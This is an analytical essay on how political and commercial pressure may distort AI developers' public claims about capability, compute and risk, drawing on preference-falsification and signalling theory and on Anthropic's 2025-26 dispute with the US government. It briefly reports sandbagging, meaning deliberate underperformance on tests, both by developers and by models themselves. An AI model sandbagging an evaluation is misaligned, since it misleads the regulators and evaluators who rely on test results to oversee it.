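# Political pressure and the reliability of AI developers' public statements about their own capabilities

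## What AI developers claim and how a claim can mislead

A few companies and institutes train the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Most of what the public knows about the models comes from the developers, who run most of the tests and control the computers. According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026), the big developers work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on later ones months ahead, so their warnings often concern progress that neither the public nor the government can see.

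Governments have a stake in what these companies say. They award contracts, refuse export licences, threaten regulation, and sometimes punish a company for an unwelcome opinion. Political pressure means any such reward or penalty, whether stated or merely expected. It gives developers and their staff a reason to say something other than what they think. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for expressing a public view that differs from one's private view because of social or political pressure. People can also misstate facts under such pressure, such as how many chips a company owns. It is hard to tell from a public statement whether this has happened, because innocent causes can produce the same words.

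### Capability, compute and risk

A capability claim concerns what a model can do, such as the share of questions it answers correctly on a benchmark (a standard test set) or the longest software task it can finish without help. A compute claim concerns the chips, electricity and processor-hours that went into a model. A risk claim concerns how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. Risk claims are the hardest to check. Outsiders with access to a model can rerun a benchmark, and chips take up space and draw power, both of which can be measured, but there is no comparable measurement for checking a "10% chance of catastrophe".

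On average, AI developers disclose more about capability than about risk or compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average company met 40% of the indicators on capability, 32% on risk and 26% on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the nine compute indicators and, unlike the average company, did better on risk (60%) than on capability (25%). Outsiders also cannot necessarily check the results that companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only two released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them, and none disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

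AI developers make public claims in papers and technical reports, in the documentation they release with a model (often called a "model card" or "system card"), in interviews and social media posts, in testimony to legislators, and in filings with securities regulators. Some also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. Only three commit the developer to publishing its risk assessments on an ongoing basis, and most list only the kinds of risk they cover.

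A company can sound quite different from one channel to the next. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) gives two examples. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might be only six to twelve months away. In its October prospectus for investors, the company wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention," without giving a timeframe or a specific scenario in that passage. This difference is not strong evidence of insincerity, because lawyers write risk factors to cover anything a shareholder might later sue over, while a chief executive giving a warning wants people to remember it. It is therefore safer to compare a filing with the previous year's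 filing than with an interview.

### Pressure can push a claim up or down

All six cases below are invented.

| Subject | Claim pushed up | Claim pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A developer bidding for a defence contract says its model can plan logistics unaided. Its engineers know that the model fails half the time. | A new law requires a licence for any model above a set score on a hacking test. A developer tests half-heartedly and reports a score just under the line. |
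| Compute | A state-backed institute announces a cluster of 100,000 chips for the sake of national prestige. It has 60,000. | A company that bought chips in breach of export controls says it trained its model on fewer, older ones. |
| Risk | A developer exaggerates the danger of freely downloadable models, hoping that the government will restrict its rivals. | A minister calls talk of catastrophe unpatriotic. A chief executive who privately fears one now talks only about growth. |

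The long argument over how cheaply DeepSeek trained its models belongs in the right-hand column of the compute row. In the capability row, the right-hand case is called sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

Political pressure can push a developer to overstate or understate what its models can do. A defence ministry wants to hear that a model is powerful, while a regulator may penalise the developer for saying so. Even the threat of regulation may lead companies to emphasise danger rather than play it down. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who met the threat of regulation by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with potential future risks. Whether or not he is right about the motive, readers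 cannot correct every developer's statements by applying a fixed discount, because some statements may understate a model's capabilities.

### Five things that look alike from outside

If a developer announces that its new model gives hackers no meaningful help, the company may be lying, or it may have tested the model badly and believe the result. The claim may be true of the version it tested, with all the safeguards on, but leave out what happened with them off. The company may also have said the opposite last year and changed its mind for good reasons. When a company makes no announcement, its silence is even harder to interpret.

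Outright falsehood is rarer in the public record than one might guess, and the known cases tend to have blurred edges. When Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he said of the published benchmark scores for the company's Llama 4 model that "results were fudged a little bit". As The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may well have been real. What misled readers was the implication that a single model had earned them all. (LeCun was leaving to found his own AI company, so he was not a disinterested witness either.)

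That is already close to selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes only the facts that favour it. Outsiders have difficulty detecting this because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". Outside assessors are only a partial remedy, because developers who give them non-public information can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and whether it is published.

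AI developers often don't publish information about their models. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was so late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took up the matter. Wan and colleagues noticed that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Silence doesn't always mean that a company has something to hide. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, so some may be keeping their commitments without showing it. Sometimes the law explains why a company says little. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially filed for a share offering, it did so in a few sentences,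 under a securities rule that limits what such notices may contain. Companies are seldom silent because they lack the information. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they already produce for their own use much of what disclosure rules would require.

Developers who make honest errors mostly understate their models' capabilities. A test can miss an ability that a better prompt, or better software around the model, would have brought out, which is why *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also cites demonstrations of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, by the model itself rather than its developer. A developer unaware that its model was doing this would report too low a figure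 in good faith.

AI executives also sometimes change what they say. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, collects what it calls inconsistent statements by AI executives. In one entry, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that the bad case for AI is "lights out for all of us", and later that artificial general intelligence will "change the world much less than we think". *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (Olson, 2026) describes a similar shift in Altman's warnings, from existential risk in 2023 to lost jobs, and treats both as salesmanship. Perhaps they were, but he may also have learned something in between, or been answering a different question, since a technology could both destroy jobs and endanger civilisation. The public record doesn't establish why his statements changed. Other entries on the ControlAI list are even weaker evidence, because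 they pair general support for regulation with lobbying against a particular bill, and a person can sincerely want regulation and dislike the bill.

### The company's line and the insider's view

Strictly speaking, only people have private beliefs. A company has an official position, which executives, lawyers and press officers usually review. It also has insiders, meaning current or former employees and executives who know unpublished facts about its models. The official position can differ from what insiders believe without anyone lying.

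In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that in his view the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%, and that his employer still had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took the post either for a communications blunder or for calculated fear marketing weeks before the company sold shares. These readings contradict each other, since the company would not have wanted a blunder, yet people drew both from the same post. Axios leans toward the simpler explanation that Hubinger said what he thought, noting that prominent figures in the field have said similar things for years.

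Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than two dozen sources had spoken of a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. This is good evidence that worry is common among staff. But the executives who approve each company's official statements may have seen the same test results and drawn a calmer conclusion, so the staff's worry alone does not show that those statements are insincere. Anyone who accuses a developer of hiding its beliefs should specify whether they mean the beliefs of the chief executive, the board, or the team that ran the tests.

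### The problem in notation

For one person and one question, write

S = B + P + E

where S is the public statement, B the private belief (what the person would say if no reward or penalty hung on the answer), P the shift due to pressure, and E the error that creeps in between belief and statement without anyone intending it. Say an executive privately puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. She expects trouble from the government if she sounds alarmist, so she says 12%, and a journalist rounds this to 10%. Then B = 20, P = −8, E = −2 and S = 10. Readers see only the 10.

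*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity as between 10% and 25%. Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Some of that difference may have arisen in the retelling.

B can also differ from the truth. If a developer's tests missed a dangerous ability, its B is mistaken, and removing P and E perfectly would recover only that mistaken B. P includes lies, and it also includes selective disclosure if S is taken to be the impression that a statement leaves. When a developer says nothing, S has no value.

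Now suppose the executive says 5% the following year. The change in her statement is

ΔS = ΔB + ΔP + ΔE

and the drop of five points could come from reassuring new evidence, from a more threatening government or from a careless interviewer. One observed number cannot fix three unknown ones, however closely one reads the statement. Progress needs a second observation for which one of the terms is known or close to zero, such as the same person's answer under a credible promise of anonymity. For compute there is another way round, which is to measure the chips or the power directly and leave the speaker's beliefs out of it.

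### Commercial motives

Governments are not the only audience. Developers also speak to investors, customers and the researchers they hope to hire, and each of these can shift a statement too. The equation therefore needs another term:

S = B + P + C + E

with C for the commercial shift. It is a serious rival to P. Wan and colleagues account for the disclosure pattern they found almost entirely in business terms: capability results help to sell a model, risk results could invite lawsuits, and compute may be a competitive secret. Somebody who saw only that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose nothing on compute might suspect national-security pressure, and the figures give no support for preferring that explanation. They do show that silence is partly a choice, since IBM and the American developer Writer met every compute indicator.

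People disagree about whether commercial motives lead AI developers to overstate or understate risk. Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus and concluded that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Nolan read the same document and found "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public. Their readings conflict less than they seem to, because Nolan was comparing the prospectus with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz, it seems, with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. A commercial motive can explain both more alarm and less, so it explains very little until somebody specifies the audience and what that audience wants to hear.

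The accusers also have commercial interests. Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, spoke of "a big lie" in an interview with VandeHei (2026), published as *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*. He may believe the accusation, but he would also benefit if customers believed it.

Political pressure is hard to separate from commercial pressure because governments often apply it through money. Nolan reports that Anthropic, in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. If the company's public tone had softened after the dispute began, either fear of the government or fear of losing sales could have explained the change. The two are easier to tell apart when they push in opposite directions. If investors reward boasting about capability and a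 government starts to penalise it, pressure from investors is unlikely to explain a sudden shift to more modest claims.

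## Why insiders say what they do not believe, and what listeners can infer

Kuran developed his theory to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. Kuran (1989) recounts in *Sparks and prairie fires* that the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he went into exile. Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who directed the revolution from abroad, proclaimed that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran's explanation starts with one person deciding what to say in public, and much of it also applies to an engineer deciding whether to call her employer's model dangerous.

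### What a person weighs

In Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a speaker cares about the outcome, about her reputation and about being true to herself. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, sets out these three kinds of benefit, which one can write as

U(y) = O(y) + R(y) + N(y, x)

y is the view she states and x is her private view. O is the value to her of what her statement helps bring about, and R is the value to her of other people's reactions. N is the satisfaction of speaking honestly, which is greatest when y equals x and shrinks as the difference between them grows. She states the y that gives the highest total.

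In Rasmusen's example, a person privately favours 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, but saying 70 would help her reputation most. She says 30 if she cares little about reputation, and 70 if she thinks she cannot affect the outcome and doesn't much mind misstating her view. She is more likely to say something in between.

Kuran's 1989 model is simpler. It leaves out O, because one person among millions has almost no influence on who governs, and people can only declare support for the government or for the opposition. The reward for taking a side grows with the number of people already on it, so each person's best choice depends on what she expects everyone else to do.

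An example with invented numbers shows how this works inside a company. Let x be an engineer's private worry about a model, from 0 (none) to 1 (certain that it is dangerous), and let q be the share of her colleagues she expects to speak out. Endorsing the official view that the model is safe earns her 1 − q in reputation and 1 − x in honesty. Speaking out earns her q in reputation and x in honesty. The two choices are equally good when q = 1 − x, so she speaks out only if she expects more than that share of her colleagues to do so. If her worry is 0.8, her threshold is a fifth of her colleagues.

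Suppose the government threatens people who speak out, and this reduces the reward for speaking by 0.4. Everyone's threshold then rises by 0.2. An engineer who is certain of the danger would have spoken alone before, but now she too waits until a fifth of the staff have spoken. Even if everyone in the company were certain, nobody would say so, because each person would be waiting for others.

Kuran reached the same conclusion with more general curves. Growing discontent can create the conditions for a revolution but cannot start one by itself, while a change in rewards and penalties can do both. He cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and the level of collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960. That finding fits his theory, but also others in which discontent alone isn't enough.

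### How one changed threshold can bring out nine speakers

Kuran's ten-person example, from *Now out of Never* (1991), his article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, shows how abruptly public statements can change. The ten people have these thresholds, in per cent:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
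| After | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

Person 1 speaks whatever the others do. At first she is the only dissenter, because she is 10% of the group and nobody else will speak until at least 20% have. Then person 2's threshold falls from 20% to 10%, so he joins her and the share reaches 20%. That brings in person 3, which raises the share to 30% and brings in person 4, and so on up to person 9. Person 10 stays silent because he would speak only if everybody already had. The number of public dissenters rises from one to nine, although only person 2's threshold has changed.

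The outcome depends heavily on the next person's threshold. If person 3's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same change in person 2 would have produced only two speakers. That difference raises the group's average threshold by only one point, so even a good survey of how people feel on average could miss it.

Public statements can therefore change abruptly while beliefs barely move. If a dozen AI researchers voice alarm within a month (a resignation in September 2026 may have prompted something like this), they need not have learned anything new that month. Their public calm in the years before is equally poor evidence that they were not worried.

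A laboratory experiment supports the part of the theory about timing. In *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, Duffy and Lafky (2021) put students in groups of twelve and assigned each a private preference, X or Y. All began with X, and over 20 rounds their preferences switched to Y one at a time. In every round, each student publicly chose X or Y. Choosing in line with one's preference paid up to $9. Choosing against it paid up to $6.43 where the pressure to conform was strong and up to $3 where it was weak. Either payment shrank as more of the group chose differently. Under strong pressure, the first student whose preference switched would therefore earn 75 cents for choosing Y or $6.43 for choosing X if everyone else chose X.

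Under weak pressure, groups began to change early and then disagreed in public for a long time, while under strong pressure they began late and finished quickly. Most groups eventually moved to Y, but a few under strong pressure kept choosing X even after all twelve members had come to prefer Y. Because Duffy and Lafky paid people to conform, the experiment provides little evidence about how much conformity matters to people outside a laboratory. It does suggest that strong pressure makes public positions change later and more suddenly, which makes the change harder to predict.

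### From whole nations to small companies

Kuran's theory is mainly about preferences in large populations, whereas this section is about the factual beliefs of a few thousand people who work together and talk to each other.

The easier step is to extend the idea from preferences to facts. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, applies it to what people believe as well as what they prefer, and Kuran calls misstating what one knows "knowledge falsification". Khomeini's public forecast was a claim about facts. Rasmusen also describes Solomon Asch's experiment, in which subjects had to say which lines were the same length after actors had given an obviously wrong answer. He reports that 32% of the subjects repeated that answer.

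But on factual questions, Rasmusen points out, people may also follow others because they trust their judgment, as diners in a Korean restaurant might let the one who knows the food order for everybody. An engineer who hears that the testing team found a model safe may simply believe the team. In that case her private belief has changed, and pressure has not distorted her statement. An outside listener cannot tell her apart from a colleague who is afraid to disagree.

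Group size affects whether people say what they believe. Kuran could leave out how much people value the outcome because no single citizen could affect it. Rasmusen objects that people in small groups know their speeches and votes may be decisive. If six people are deciding whether to release a model, an engineer who puts the risk at 20% might say 40% to tip the decision, or 5% to seem moderate enough to be heard. Small groups therefore give people a motive to misstate their beliefs even without government pressure, but also a motive to be candid, since speaking up might change the decision.

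Colleagues also tend to know each other's views. The revolutions Kuran describes surprise people because the discontented hide their views from one another as well as from the police. Hiding them is harder among people who share test results, and the sources who took their worries to reporters in November 2026 had presumably talked to each other. Still, knowing that others agree doesn't remove the penalty for saying so. In half of Duffy and Lafky's groups, the students could work out exactly how many preferences had switched, and they conformed anyway. The other groups, who could only estimate the number, changed later, but mostly because their preferences switched more slowly. A cascade at an AI company might therefore surprise the public much more than the staff.

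The theory also assumes that each dissenter runs less risk as dissent grows. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, calls this assumption weak, noting that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered. The assumption looks reasonable for staff facing an employer, who can dismiss one safety researcher much more easily than the whole team. It is less reasonable for companies facing a state. A government that hears the same warning from five developers might relent, or might decide it has a bigger problem and pass a harsher law.

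Slee also objects that one can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising, because beforehand there is no observable difference between a nation of people hiding their views and a nation of contented citizens. This seems too strong. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and something close to a secret ballot can be held beforehand, for instance a survey with credible anonymity. Communist Czechoslovakia had its own opinion research and guarded it closely. *Now out of Never* quotes the official bulletin telling pollsters that its contents were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Slee's objection does hold against anyone who infers hidden alarm from a calm public record alone, since contented staff would produce the same record.

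### What a listener can learn from words that cost nothing

Listeners adjust for speakers' motives, and speakers know it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a well-informed sender can convey to a receiver who will act on the message, when lying carries no direct penalty and the two want somewhat different things. They found that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Messages can carry more information when the two sides' interests are closer. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, Kono and Kandori (2021) replaced the proof, which contained incorrect statements, but the theorem itself was correct.

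In an invented example, a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator sets the strictness of the rules on the same scale and wants it to match the danger, but the developer wants it 10 points below the danger. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the strictness the regulator sets and the strictness that side wants.

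Exact reports cannot stay credible here. If the regulator believed them, a developer whose model's danger was 50 would report 40. The regulator would learn to add 10, and the developer would start reporting 30. Two vague messages can stay credible, with "low" meaning any danger up to 70 and "high" meaning anything above it. The regulator sets strictness at the middle of each range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer at exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, halfway between 35 and 85, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Developers below 70 prefer to say "low" and those above 70 prefer to say "high", so both tell the truth.

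Suppose the developer would also lose a government contract under strict rules, and so wants strictness 20 points below the danger. The dividing line moves to 90. The developer still uses "low" truthfully, but the regulator learns very little from the word because it covers nine-tenths of the scale. Once the gap reaches 25 points, the regulator can learn nothing from the developer's messages. This may explain some of the vagueness in developers' safety documents, although lawyers can also cause it.

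The regulator who hears "low" and sets strictness at 35 is right on average but can't tell a danger of 5 from one of 65. Adjusting for a speaker's motives can remove the bias from a statement, but it can't recover detail the speaker left out.

### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

A speaker with no selfish motive can also distort what she says. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants what the listener wants, but knows the listener suspects some advisers of favouring one decision regardless of the facts. Recommending that decision makes her look biased even when it is right, so she has a reason to lie. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys nothing.

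Suppose that of 100 insiders (again invented), 80 are honest and 20 would warn of danger whatever they saw, and that the danger is real half the time. If the honest insiders tell the truth, 40 of them warn on average, along with the 20 who always do. Only 40 of the 60 warnings then come from honest insiders, so a listener who hears a warning should lower the chance that the speaker is honest from 80% to 67%. A reassurance raises that chance to 100%, because only honest insiders ever give one. An honest insider who has seen a real danger therefore has an incentive to deny it, since reporting it loses them standing and denying it would gain them standing.

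An insider who says what she does not believe may even have an admirable motive. In the repeated version of Morris's game, the adviser protects her reputation only because she wants her later advice to count. A researcher might likewise play down a moderate danger this year so that ministers will still listen to her about a severe one next year.

The reaction to Hubinger's post showed that the suspicion Morris's argument requires exists in AI. Those who dismiss such warnings as marketing may be right about some of the people who warn. But as this view spreads, an honest insider has more to lose by warning, so the accusation can suppress sincere warnings as well as insincere ones. Suspicion can also discourage reassurance. Among researchers who suspect one another of making excuses for their employers, it is embarrassing to say that a model is safe.

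### When silence is bad news

So far the speaker could say anything. In two articles published in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently considered speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that theorists have mostly followed either this approach or Crawford and Sobel's. Grossman and Milgrom's approach leads to a much more encouraging result, in which the speaker reveals almost everything.

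Suppose developers hold certified safety scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each wants outsiders to think its score is high. If all of them stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 therefore publish their scores. The silent ones now have scores of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so those with a 3 publish. That lowers the average to 1.5, so those with a 2 publish too. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so outsiders can infer that a silent developer has a 1.

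The argument depends on several assumptions, and most of them fail for AI developers at least some of the time. One is that outsiders know the developer has a score. Suppose that half of all developers never ran the test. Outsiders then can't tell a silent developer with a 1 or a 2 from one with no result. They should assume a score of about 2.6 when they hear nothing, so the developer with a 2 is better off silent. Large developers usually do have the results, though perhaps not for an unusual test they had no obligation to run.

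A developer's silence suggests bad results only if outsiders can verify what it publishes and publishing would do it little harm. Outsiders can seldom verify capability results, and publishing them could harm the developer by revealing a trade secret or provoking a government. If officials punish companies for publishing assessments of catastrophic risk, whatever their conclusions, a developer with good results may stay silent too.

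The assumption that fits AI worst is that everyone agrees which results are good. An investor may hope for a high score on a hacking test while a regulator hopes for a low one. If the developer publishes nothing and both assume the worst, the investor will conclude that the model is weak and the regulator that it is dangerous, so at least one of them will be wrong.

A developer's silence is therefore most informative when the developer has certainly run a test, has published the result before, and has no new legal or commercial reason to stop. AI21 Labs' silence in 2025 about its training compute meets only some of these conditions. The company could evidently work out the figure a year earlier, but it may have come to value secrecy more.

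### How much one reassurance is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to put a number on what a single statement is worth. All the figures in this example are invented. Before a developer says anything, a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is safe. Without political pressure, developers call a safe model safe 95% of the time and an unsafe one safe 30% of the time, because tests miss things and some companies lie. When they don't call a model safe, they issue a warning. After hearing "safe", the listener should believe that the model is safe with probability

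(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76

Suppose that 100 of 200 models are safe, and that developers call 95 of the safe models and 30 of the unsafe ones safe. Of the 125 models called safe, 76% are safe. If the government punishes alarming statements and developers then call 80 of the unsafe models safe, a listener hears "safe" about 175 models, of which only 54% are safe. That is four points above the 50% she would have assumed before hearing anything.

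This also hurts developers of safe models, because a listener now has good reason to discount their statements even though they are as true as before. If she doesn't know whether a developer is under pressure and considers both possibilities equally likely, she should put the probability that its model is safe at 63%.

Without a further assumption, the arithmetic doesn't show that warnings become more credible under pressure, even though speakers now give something up by issuing them.

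| | No pressure | Pressure silences true warnings only | Pressure also deters false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that draw a warning | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Safe models that draw a warning | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that a model is unsafe, after a warning | 93% | 80% | 95% |
| Chance that a model is safe, after "safe" | 76% | 54% | 55% |

In the middle column, pressure has suppressed most of the true warnings and none of the false ones, so false alarms make up a larger share of the warnings that remain, and a warning is weaker evidence than before. A warning would become stronger evidence only if pressure cut false alarms by a larger proportion than true warnings. Here true warnings fall from 70% to 20%, so the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to below about 1.4%.

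In Kuran's model, people with the strongest private views find it most uncomfortable to misstate them, so they give way to pressure last. The Shah's firmest supporters, for example, stayed loyal even after his fall. If the engineers with the best evidence also hold the strongest views, pressure will silence the doubtful warnings first, and those that survive will be better supported on average. But people can hold strong views on poor evidence. Pressure also does little to deter some people who raise false alarms, such as a former employee who is raising money for a rival company and has no government contracts to lose.

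## The record of government pressure on AI developers

People learn what rewards and penalties to expect from a government largely by watching how it treats others. Most of the public evidence of pressure on AI developers comes from the United States since October 2025, and most of that concerns Anthropic. The company has openly criticised the government and has sued it, and lawsuits reveal emails and memos that would otherwise have stayed private.

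### The charge of fear-mongering

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", accusing the company of scaring people to get rules that would suit it. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

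Sacks made no threat, but he spoke for a White House whose agencies were Anthropic's customers, and the company answered quickly. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week later Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). It lists a defence agreement worth up to $200 million, Anthropic's praise for the president's AI Action Plan and an energy summit that Amodei had attended with Trump. Amodei stood by two positions the administration disliked. He had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, and he had supported SB 53, a Californian law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. He also denied that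 Anthropic's models were unusually biased, and 404 Media covered the denial under the headline *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

Amodei neither repeated Clark's fear nor withdrew it. He promised to speak honestly about "risks and benefits" but described no particular catastrophe and mostly discussed points of agreement. Kuran's theory predicts that change of emphasis, but it would also be expected because Amodei was defending the company's policy positions against Sacks's attack. If the criticism did soften him, the effect wore off within three months. In January 2026 he published a long essay in which he warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, including in democracies.

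### The Pentagon dispute

By then Anthropic was arguing privately with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) later set out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It had no technical means of enforcing these two and could not directly see how the department used the model.

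The dispute was partly about capability. Amodei told the department in emails that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous lethal warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. Suppliers don't usually tell a military customer that their product isn't good enough, and saying so put a large contract at risk. That makes the claim more believable than a boast would have been, although it also benefited Anthropic. Semafor observes that most of the company's fights with the White House strengthened its safety-first reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire.

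On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because the department would be labelling the company a danger to national security while treating its product as essential to it.

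Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with the company, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic later said the government's action had led to hundreds of millions of dollars in cancelled, shortened or delayed contracts, according to TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism*.

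Within hours of the announcements, Amodei posted an angry message to his staff, which leaked on 4 March. According to Semafor, he railed against OpenAI, which had just made its own deal with the Pentagon, and called Trump a petty dictator. The leak came as the White House was looking for a way to ease the dispute. A day later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of the message and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". In the same post, he announced that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court.

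An executive's statements to colleagues and to the public about the same events, written only days apart, are rarely both available. Amodei's differ greatly in tone, and the public one appeared when the company badly wanted the government to relent. Still, the message to staff is a poor measure of his private beliefs. He wrote it in anger to worried employees, who are an audience too, and it was about politics and a rival company. On whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons, the private emails disclosed in court contain the same argument as his public refusal. Those emails were part of a negotiation, so they don't prove that he believed the argument, but they contain no sign that his private view on that question differed from his public one.

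### Two courts disagree about the cause

Anthropic had criticised the government and turned down its contract terms in the same few weeks, so the courts had to decide whether the government had punished it for the criticism or the refusal. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion in a separate case about the same "supply chain risk" designation. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the central part of the appeals court's decision.

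Lin relied on what officials had said and done. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. In it, the government complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, the department kept negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage and wanted to make a public example of a critic.

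Two of the three appeals court judges concluded from the timing that the department acted because of Anthropic's refusal, not its advocacy. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department took no action against it throughout 2024 and 2025 and had even awarded it a contract. The department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks collapsed. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the action was unlawful on other grounds and did not decide the speech question.

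The majority's before-and-after comparison is fairly good, but it is weakened by the fact that the criticism became more frequent and more pointed in January and February 2026, while officials were reading about the dispute in the press. Lin's evidence shows resentment of the criticism but does not show that officials would have acted if Anthropic had signed. Perhaps the refusal triggered the punishment and the criticism made it harsher. A refused contract term easily explains why a customer goes elsewhere, but it less obviously explains why the customer's other suppliers would be forbidden to deal with the company at all.

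Neither ruling had settled the dispute by the end of September. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the government said it would appeal against Lin's decision. Stanciuc's (2026) *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* reports that Anthropic was considering its options after the other ruling.

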